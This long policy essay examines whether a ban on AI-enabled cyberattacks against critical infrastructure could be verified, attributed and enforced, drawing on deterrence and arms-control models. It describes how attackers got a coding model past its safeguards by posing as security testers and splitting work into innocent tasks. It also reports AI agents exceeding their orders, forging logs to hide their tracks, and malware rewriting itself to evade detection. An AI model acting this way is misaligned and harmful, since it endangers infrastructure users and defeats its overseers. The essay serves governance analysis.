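# Can an international red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks be verified or enforced?

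## What the red line would forbid, and the case that it cannot be policed

In AI governance, a red line is a specific act or capability that states agree to forbid in all circumstances. Since 2025, scientists, former ministers and security researchers have urged governments to set one against AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (the power, water, hospital, finance and communications systems that a society depends on). A cyberattack is AI-enabled when AI plans or carries out a substantial part of the work. An attack would count if an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps by itself) found the weak point in a utility's network, broke in and worked its way to the controls, but not if a hacker only asked a chatbot to tidy up some code.

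Cyber operations run largely by AI already exist. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. The AI did eighty to ninety percent of the work, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The group was spying and disrupted no services, but an intruder who can read a network's files is often well placed to damage it.

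Sceptics of a red line argue that nobody could police it, and they seldom defend the attacks it would forbid. Policing it would require both verification and enforcement. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party complies and judging whether that evidence is good enough. Enforcement means imposing consequences on a violator that make violation less attractive. For cyberattacks, both usually depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible.

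### Three rules under one name

People who call for a red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks often want to forbid different things, and the choice determines what an accuser would have to prove.

An effects rule forbids an outcome, such as disrupting another country's power grid. The accuser must show that the disruption happened, that a cyber operation caused it and that a particular state was behind the operation. The victim holds much of this evidence in its damaged machines and network records. The accuser doesn't have to show that AI was involved, because a blackout caused by human hackers also breaks the rule.

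A human-control rule forbids letting an AI system launch such an attack on its own authority. To prove a violation, the accuser must show that no authorised person approved the attack. But the attacking government holds the orders, the agent's permissions and the record of its decisions. To the victim, an attack that an officer approved may look identical to one that an agent began by itself.

A capability rule forbids building or releasing AI systems able to carry out such attacks. A state or company can break it long before anyone is harmed, and proving a breach means testing the model against an agreed threshold, which is hard to set. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends fixing one point where behaviour is plainly acceptable and another where it is plainly not, then using case studies to narrow the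 grey area between them. Developers would then have to prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side. The post concedes that they probably could not do so for many current language models, because the models' inner workings are opaque and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards.

Suppose a state sends an AI agent into a neighbour's electricity network with orders to map it and stay hidden. The agent instead opens the breakers and cuts power to a region. The state admits that it sent the agent but says the agent exceeded its orders. That excuse is now plausible. In July 2026, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks by forging logs, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

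The admission makes this an easier case because it settles attribution, but whether the state is in breach still depends on the rule. Under an effects rule, it is in breach if the drafters made states responsible for whatever their agents do. If the drafters covered only intended damage, the state can use its excuse as a defence, and the dispute is then about its intentions, of which the victim knows almost nothing.

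Under a human-control rule, the same excuse is close to a confession, because the state has said that a machine attacked a power grid without a human decision. The state could instead say that an officer gave the order, which would satisfy the rule but amount to admitting a deliberate attack. If the rule forbids *delegating* the decision, however, the state's lawyers can reply that nobody delegated anything and the agent malfunctioned. The case then depends on the state's own files. After Hugging Face, it is fair to doubt how useful those files would be as evidence, even if the state handed them over in good faith.

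Under a rule that bans the capability itself, the agent's orders don't matter. The blackout shows that the agent could cause one, so whoever built it was in breach from the start. The builder may not be the state that used it. The group in Anthropic's case used an American company's product, and an attacker could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The proof also comes only after the blackout, although the rule is meant to work in advance.

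An effects rule that ignores intent leaves the least to argue about.

### The proposals, sorted

States already have something close to an effects rule. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, with American, Chinese and Russian members, recommended that states not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The norm is voluntary and does not mention AI, and because it covers only intentional damage, the state in the blackout case could argue that it did not intend the harm. The Just Security article, which draws on research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would build on norms of this kind. It urges states to affirm that the existing prohibitions apply equally to autonomous cyber agents, and to promise never to use such agents against nuclear command systems. It does not call for a ban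 on the agents themselves, arguing that strategic incentives would defeat one.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, makes a similar proposal. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She places this suggestion under misuse by nonstate actors, so it commits the two governments to working together against criminals and terrorists more clearly than it limits what their own forces may do.

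Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have set out the human-control rule most fully, in a pair of proposals. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019, and Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents their American and Chinese views side by side. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. That rule alone would not protect power stations, since a general could still order an attack on them. Jiang also wants protections around energy, finance and healthcare, so his proposal is partly an effects rule. He asks for a shared definition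 of "meaningful human control" as well, because otherwise the two countries could use the same words for very different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS also address attacks that agents run by themselves, in their April 2026 Foreign Affairs essay *Cyberwar's New Frontier*. IAPS's summary of the essay, *In Foreign Affairs*, presents autonomous cyber agents as a new category of threat that existing law and policy do not fit, and calls for new international norms alongside technical defences.

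Campaigners lean towards the capability rule. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its example for cyber would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At a minimum, this would cover two capabilities. One is autonomously carrying out a complete attack against a hardened target, which a laboratory could test. The other is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Testing a model alone could not establish this second capability, because it also depends on how quickly the defenders work.

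The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists, proposed a stricter version. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. AI systems may already have crossed this line. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic then shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could harden their own systems (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). A ban on the ability would have kept the tool from those defenders too, so controlling release is the more realistic form of the rule.

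### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any of these rules would mean little without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after a single official meeting in Geneva under President Biden. According to a source quoted by Reuters, the American side wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information.

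The first session took place in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump wrote that same week that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that his summit with Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although officials had announced plans for a line for reporting AI incidents. By 10 November, Bessent was saying the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

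Something resembling a human-control rule followed in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's wording is loose on the points that matter for cyberattacks. "Involved" is weaker than "in command", "major" has no definition, and an intelligence agency could argue that its work inside a foreign grid is not a military operation. At the start of December 2026, the two governments therefore had a dialogue, an agreed alert channel and a principle known from Bessent's account. As he described them, none of the three puts power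 grids or hospitals off limits.

MacCarthy and Schonander argued in July that the US and China might eventually discuss red lines, but only after confidence-building has restored some trust. They object to treating the talks as arms control, in which each side gives something up because the other does. They would rather have technical experts meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with each country acting on what it learns for its own reasons. Their reasons are partly practical. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical specialists while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade grievances. They also expect Beijing to see any pressure over its open-weight models as an attempt to hold back its industry. These objections concern when and how to negotiate, and leave open whether a red line could be checked if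 the two sides did agree on one.

### The sceptics' argument

The case that it could not be checked is older than the current AI systems. Its clearest statement is by Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, then research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Brought up to date for AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A rule restrains states only if others are likely to trace and punish breaches.
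2. Victims trace cyberattacks too slowly and uncertainly, and punish them too weakly.
3. Dual use (the same tools serve permitted and forbidden purposes) and secrecy rule out inspection.
4. Monitoring AI itself cannot replace inspection.

If all four hold, a red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks would restrain nobody who wanted to cross it.

Borghard and Lonergan grant that attribution has improved. But a victim must be confident enough to justify retaliation, and must then persuade the treaty's other members, some of whom lack the skill to check the evidence. Punishment becomes less effective as months pass between the breach and its discovery. The victim may be unable to retaliate in kind at that moment, and a response outside cyberspace is hard to match to a violation that did only virtual damage. Matching the response is easier when the violation is a blackout, because anyone can see the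 damage. AI may make attribution harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a platform on which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and warns that authorship and accountability become much harder to establish when machines act at scale for a few humans.

They also object to inspection. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need broad access to a government's networks. No state would allow that, and the inspectors would learn where those networks were weak, which is information an attacker needs. Spying on the other side instead would mean breaking into its systems, whereas Cold War satellites could photograph missile sites without touching them. A government that catches the intruder may be unable to tell a compliance check from the first stage of an attack. There is also a political obstacle, as the newsletter ChinaTalk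 describes Beijing as hesitant to offer the transparency on which traditional arms control rests.

Borghard and Lonergan also object that states cannot count virtual weapons, which their owners can regenerate at will, and cannot foresee what next year's tools will do. Both objections would be problems for a capability rule, but they matter little for an effects rule, since states can forbid a blackout without counting weapons.

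Premise 4 is a newer objection to proposals to monitor the AI industry instead of the hackers. The Global Call, for example, proposes an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit AI systems. Sceptics argue that even if monitoring computing power reveals something about a model's training, the finished model is a file that its owner can copy and run out of an auditor's sight.

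All of this depends on premise 1, which rests on simple deterrence. Suppose an attack is worth G to a state, others trace it with probability p, and the state loses C if it is punished. The state has reason to hold back only if p × C is larger than G. If the victim has a one in four chance of proving its case, the attacker must stand to lose more than four times what the attack was worth. Because p and C are multiplied, weak tracing makes a weak punishment deter even less. Rivals can make the same calculation and will see little point in restraining themselves.

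The main rival view is that a norm can restrain states without verification. A state may gain little from breaking the norm, or even lose by it. MacCarthy and Schonander give the example of November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspector checks this, and by their account neither side's restraint depended on the other's; the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A state can also suffer for a violation that nobody has proved, if mere suspicion loses it partners or provokes the same conduct in return. Defenders of this view often also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

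How far the nuclear example carries over depends on the rule. A government has reason to control an attack agent tightly, since an agent that exceeds its orders could start a war nobody chose. That favours a human-control rule, but a government that wants secrecy also has a reason to loosen control, because an agent that never communicates with its operators is harder to detect. Self-interest supports an effects rule much less, because an enemy's power grid is a valuable wartime target, and a state that expects a war will want to keep the option of attacking it. Outsiders could judge an effects rule most easily, but states would also be most tempted to break it, so premise 1 looks hard to escape for that rule.

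## Can an attack be traced to a state and punished?

The sceptics' second premise is that victims trace cyberattacks poorly and punish them weakly. To trace an attack to a state, the victim has to notice the attack, work out which group did it, connect that group to a government, and then convince other states without revealing how it knows.

### From damage to blame

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration halted all flights in the United States. In the first hours, Altman and Rogoway could not say whether an internal glitch or an outside action was responsible (*FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, 2026). By late afternoon two law enforcement officials had told CNN that preliminary reports suggested the cause was not a cyberattack. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands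 of flights* (2026), and sources blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that bad actors had caused them. Whittaker (2026), who has covered outages for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that the cause is almost never an attack.

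AI indirectly makes this first step harder. AI tools are finding software flaws quickly, organisations are rushing to patch them, and hurried patches break things. Segal (2026), in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, blames the recent failures on this haste. As accidental failures become more common, it becomes easier to mistake a real attack for a bad update.

Victims can fail to recognise a foreign state's attack or wrongly suspect a foreign state. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, the Iranians spent more than a year suspecting faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the opposite error. When Australia's online census crashed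 in 2016, people suspected a foreign intelligence service, but months of investigation found an amateur attack on a badly built system. The commentary adds that organisations reportedly take eight months on average to identify and contain a data breach. A blackout is obvious immediately, so a rule based on an attack's effects avoids part of this delay, but the victim still has to find the cause.

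To identify the group behind an attack, investigators compare the intruder's code, server addresses and working habits with those from earlier cases. Analysts used shared code to connect Stuxnet with two spying tools, Duqu and Flame, according to a report for IAPS by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). Attackers know this and plant false traces. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Investigators also make mistakes of their own. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

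Connecting a group to a government is often even harder, because many groups are neither military units nor plain criminals. Uren (2025) writes in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?* that China relies on loosely controlled contractors such as i-Soon. The United States is moving in a similar direction. A presidential memorandum of August 2026, analysed by Just Security, sets up a programme for private firms to run federally controlled cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum treats a group as criminal unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, so a gang that takes only some of its orders from a ministry still counts as criminal.

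An attack's sophistication used to help trace it to a state, because only a few states could afford the specialists for a difficult operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI to let criminal groups carry out such operations, and individuals carry out simpler ones. A sophisticated attack would then be weaker evidence that a state was behind it.

Finally, the accuser has to persuade other governments, whose support a treaty would need. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it said it could not share all its evidence because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods. Publishing everything would show the attacker which of its own systems or people have been compromised, but if the accuser withholds evidence, other governments have to trust it.

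### What the provider saw

The operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of an AI-run campaign, and it shows how much tracing can depend on one company's records. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. A handful of the roughly thirty attempted intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's systems detected the sustained activity in mid-September, and the company spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and warned the targets.

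Anthropic could reconstruct all this because the attackers had typed their instructions into Claude. Each target saw only what reached its own network, and most of that came from ordinary open-source testing tools, which give little indication of who is using them. Anthropic, in turn, could see only the attackers' use of Claude. It had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its published report does not explain how it reached that judgement. The report is strong evidence of what the AI did, but other governments would have to take the link to the Chinese state largely on trust.

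A state planning to attack a power grid is unlikely to repeat the mistake of using an AI model hosted by an American company that keeps logs. Egan and Nie expect most AI-enabled attacks to go unseen because attackers can run open-weight models on private machines, where no provider is watching. They also point out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods. They propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time staff and the power to demand evidence. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had neither and which the Trump administration dissolved in early 2025.

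An attacker can also split the work so that no single company sees all of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that a campaign against the Mexican government combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also cite an experiment in which splitting the writing of malicious code between two older models raised the success rate from 3 to 43 percent. Other attackers have begun to erase the habits that investigators look for. PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google's analysts described in 2025, uses an AI model to rewrite its entire source code every hour.

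*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals exploiting a fictional AI model on a large scale. The officials had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. In the second round, an open-weight competitor appeared, and the officials lost even the limited leverage they had through the developer.

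### Who gave the order?

The Anthropic case suggests why a victim could seldom prove a breach of a human-control rule. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, build an exploit and use it. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the exploitation. The target would have received the same exploit if the software had skipped the approval. The speed of an attack, which peaked at several operations per second in this case, shows that a machine was carrying it out, but not who authorised it.

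Agents that work inside the victim's network with little or no contact with their operators remove another clue, because there may be no traffic to intercept. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, stress that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy. But the evidence tying an operation to a state is weaker, especially when an agent picks its own targets or escalates beyond its instructions. They also expect contractors and proxies to be early users of offensive agents, which would make state involvement even easier to deny.

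As one remedy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and banks, require an agent identifier from every outside agent that contacts them. The identifier is a digital token that stays with the agent and lists the organisation behind it, the model it runs on and what it may do. The receiving system checks the token against a trusted registry. In their example, a hospital's agent contacts an insurer to submit a claim, then requests the patient's past records. The insurer sees that the request exceeds the agent's permissions, blocks it and calls the hospital, which finds that someone had hijacked the agent.

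Identifiers would help when an attacker misuses somebody else's registered agent, because they could preserve a trail through the hijacked systems. They could also clear innocent parties, and they would let defenders set known traffic aside and look harder at the rest. But a state could run an attack agent on its own models, and the proposal acknowledges that such agents will mostly carry no identifier. An agent working through an ordinary web browser can also pass for a person.

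### How imitation weakens a clue

An invented example shows how AI affects the evidence by making imitation easy. An attack takes down a power grid. Before examining the code, the victim estimates a 50 percent chance that state A was responsible, a 30 percent chance that state B was and a 20 percent chance that criminals were. Investigators then find code typical of A. They estimate that an attack by A would leave such code 60 percent of the time, an attack by B 20 percent of the time and an attack by criminals 10 percent of the time.

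To update its suspicion, the victim multiplies each suspect's prior by the probability that the suspect would leave this code, then divides each result by the total. The results are 0.30 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.02 for the criminals, which add up to 0.38. The new suspicion of A is 0.30 divided by 0.38, or 79 percent. If AI let anyone copy A's style, so that B would leave this code with probability 0.5 and criminals with probability 0.4, the total would rise to 0.53 and the suspicion of A would be only 57 percent.

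| Suspect | Suspicion before | Chance of leaving the code if imitation is hard | Suspicion after | Chance of leaving the code if imitation is easy | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 0.6 | 79% | 0.6 | 57% |
| State B | 30% | 0.2 | 16% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Criminals | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% |

A did nothing differently in the second case. The clue lost most of its value because others could produce it too.

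But investigators rarely rely on one clue. If the victim also has independent evidence that AI cannot easily fake, such as a report from an informant, and it points to A as strongly as the code once did, the probability that A was responsible rises from 57 to 83 percent. Attribution is therefore still possible when code is easy to imitate, but it depends more on intelligence, which victims usually can't publish as they can code.

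### When better tracing deters, and when it backfires

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that better attribution does not always deter more attacks. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, who receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender can therefore raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong party. It benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates only when a suspect is likely enough to be guilty.

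In the model, deterring a state requires (p − q) × C > G, where p is the probability that it is punished if it attacks, q is the probability that it suffers retaliation when nobody has attacked, C is the harm the punishment does to it, and G is its gain from attacking. The sceptics' condition, p × C > G, leaves out q. A state that expects blame anyway has less to lose by attacking, so deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the probability of punishment. With p at 25 percent and q at 5 percent, C must be more than five times G, compared with four times under the sceptics' condition.

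Each attacker also makes it harder to blame the others. Suppose, in the invented example, that state B becomes more aggressive, so that the victim starts with 40 percent suspicion of A and 40 percent of B. Even if imitation is hard, finding the same code now raises suspicion of A to only 71 percent, down from 79. A is then less likely to face retaliation, so it may attack more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China leaves North Korea and Iran free to attack.

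In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also always does so if the defender can correctly name the newly detected attackers, or if detection improves for every kind of attack and identification stays as accurate. Blaming the wrong party weakens deterrence more than missing the attack does, so deterrence could suffer if AI makes false flags easier to stage.

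Seeking more certainty about cases that are already strong enough to provoke retaliation can backfire. Suppose the victim retaliates whenever its suspicion of state A exceeds 75 percent. If A attacks and leaves code that puts suspicion at 79 percent, the victim always retaliates. A new forensic test then splits these cases into a group where suspicion is 95 percent and a group where it is 60 percent, and the victim stops retaliating in the second group. A now escapes in about a third of the cases in which it was previously punished. A treaty that required near-certain proof before anyone could respond might have the same effect.

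Detecting more attacks can also make a defender more reluctant to act against any suspect, if the additional attacks are especially hard to attribute and could be the work of several suspects. New tools for spotting AI agents could have this effect if they reveal that an agent is at work but not who is running it. They might still be worth having, because a defender who spots an intruder can remove it.

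Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. The best commitment is to retaliate more after some kinds of attack and sometimes less after very ambiguous ones. A red line with agreed consequences could serve as such a commitment. However, the finding comes from a theoretical model, which the paper illustrates with real incidents but does not test. The model also assumes that the defender has a punishment it can and will use.

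### The record of punishment

Governments have answered cyberattacks with public blame, criminal charges, sanctions and, in at least one case, military force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Uren thinks that responses have generally been too mild to deter attacks. He says that stronger states attack weaker ones that cannot retaliate, and that between equals the issue competes with other disputes. His example is Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, which Washington badly wants to stop but which are overshadowed by disputes over tariffs, minerals and AI technology. He thinks governments do care about political consequences and the risk of retaliation, and he accepts that they have so far avoided cyber operations that directly injure or kill people. They have been less careful about physical disruption, as the attacks on Ukraine's electricity network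 showed.

The closest thing to a test of a cyber agreement without inspectors began at a summit in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. China already faced the threat of punishment, since the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was openly considering sanctions before the summit.

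In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States. The number had fallen steeply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure as likely causes. The agreement may have confirmed a change that was already under way. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline may reflect attackers who had learned to hide.

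According to the United States, the restraint did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology firms and their customers in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said the campaign broke the 2015 commitment. The men were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

The episode shows that pressure and a clear rule can coincide with real restraint, at least for a time. It is less useful as a guide to attacks on power grids. Commercial theft was so common that an outside company could chart its decline month by month, but attacks that black out a region are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence that a ban was working.

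### An accuser that both sides would believe

A mutual ban on attacking critical infrastructure was already under discussion at that time. Scott Harold, Martin Libicki and Astrid Cevallos of RAND, an American research organisation, examined the idea in *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (2016). They saw some Chinese interest in a ban, but also deep distrust of American attribution. The distrust makes sense from China's perspective, because if Washington is much better at tracing attacks, it can accuse China of cheating while China can neither check the accusation nor reliably catch the United States. In practice, the ban could then be enforced only against China.

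RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), by John Davis, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, proposed an international consortium of technical and policy experts, independent of governments, that would investigate major attacks and publish its findings. Those findings could make an accusation more believable to countries that lack the skill to check it themselves. The consortium would leave punishment to states. But it would have to rely on evidence it could show. If AI makes code easy to imitate, that kind of evidence becomes less useful, and the records of AI providers and victims matter more, which a private consortium could not force anyone to hand over.

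Direct talks could do some of what a neutral investigator cannot. In the CNAS commentary *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler want the US and Chinese militaries to discuss what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. They argue that talks would help each side tell accidents from intended uses and let Washington say in advance how it would respond to particular acts. But they cite the 2015 agreement as part of Beijing's poor record of compliance, and say that at best talks can keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from escalating.

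Such a crisis could leave no time for an investigation. The experts whose proposals AsiaOne reported in September say an AI-run intrusion into a nuclear command network might give a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang, worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. He proposes a dedicated military hotline on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The planned AI incident line could also carry such messages.

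A government that ordered an attack could use a hotline to claim that the attack was an accident. A hotline also works only if someone answers. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that junior officers have no authority to speak for the Chinese system, and that nobody in it wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer.

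## Could inspections work when the tools are dual-use and secret?

States trace attacks and talk on hotlines after an attack has started. Inspectors might catch a state earlier, while it is still building its tools or hiding in a rival's network. The sceptics' third premise is that such inspections can't work because the tools are dual-use and secret.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

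Arms control is rare even between states that would both save money by it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the side effects of monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that their own government gains too large an advantage in a war against the inspected state. If the access needed to make cheating risky also gives that advantage, no deal is possible.

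Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first state keeps to a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that fails. S is what the state loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from new weapons, and k is what those weapons cost. In the model, everyone learns of a success at once, so λ counts towards the chance of exposure.

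In an example with invented numbers, λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The temptation on the right-hand side is 3. If the rival relies on its own spies and τ is 20 percent, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the state cheats. If inspectors raise τ to 50 percent, the left-hand side rises to 5.5 and the state complies. But the inspectors might also learn how to cripple the state's defences. If that makes an attack worth 6 to the rival and the deal is worth 5, the rival will break the deal. The state can foresee this, so it never lets the inspectors in.

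The model assumes that successes are more likely to be exposed than failures, which fits cyber tools badly. A state usually wants others to know about a new nuclear weapon, but it wants to hide a new way into a power grid. If successes stay as hidden as failures, the chance of exposure without inspectors falls from 28 to 20 percent in the example, so a cyber deal would need inspectors even more.

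Iraq shows how much harm the trade-off can do. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and a security office that hid weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

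The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more successful. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides settled on narrower access, in which a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A cyber treaty would need a similar device, one that can detect a banned tool without reading its code.

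### Where cyber tools fall

Jane Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on which technologies allow such compromises. They sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and states need more intrusive inspections when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and when it is high, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Daley (2026) applies these ideas to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

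| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Missile silos: satellites can do most of the checking | Warships: states rely on intelligence or allow limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them | Biotechnology and cyber tools: agreements usually fail |

A technology's place in this grid can change. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the military missiles were in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

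Civilian and military uses of biotechnology have become harder to tell apart since the 1950s. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Cyber tools pose the same problem, because a program that scans a utility's network for weaknesses is as useful to attackers as it is to the utility's security staff.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Five spent at least some years in the bottom right corner of the grid, and the only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention. The pattern supports their theory, but they relied on their own judgment to place each technology on the grid, and states may have refused to limit cyber weapons simply because they wanted them.

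Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" with military AI in his response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Offensive cyber software may sit on both military and civilian networks. Even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which ones use AI.

The problem is worst for a rule requiring human control, because an inspector could watch an attack agent ask an officer for approval, but its owner could remove that step with a software update the next day. Kahl still rejects fatalism and suggests that the United States and China exchange their testing principles and describe their processes without handing over code. This would reveal much less secret information than an inspection, but it would also provide much weaker evidence of compliance.

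### Spying or preparing to attack?

In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. It relied heavily on stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement.

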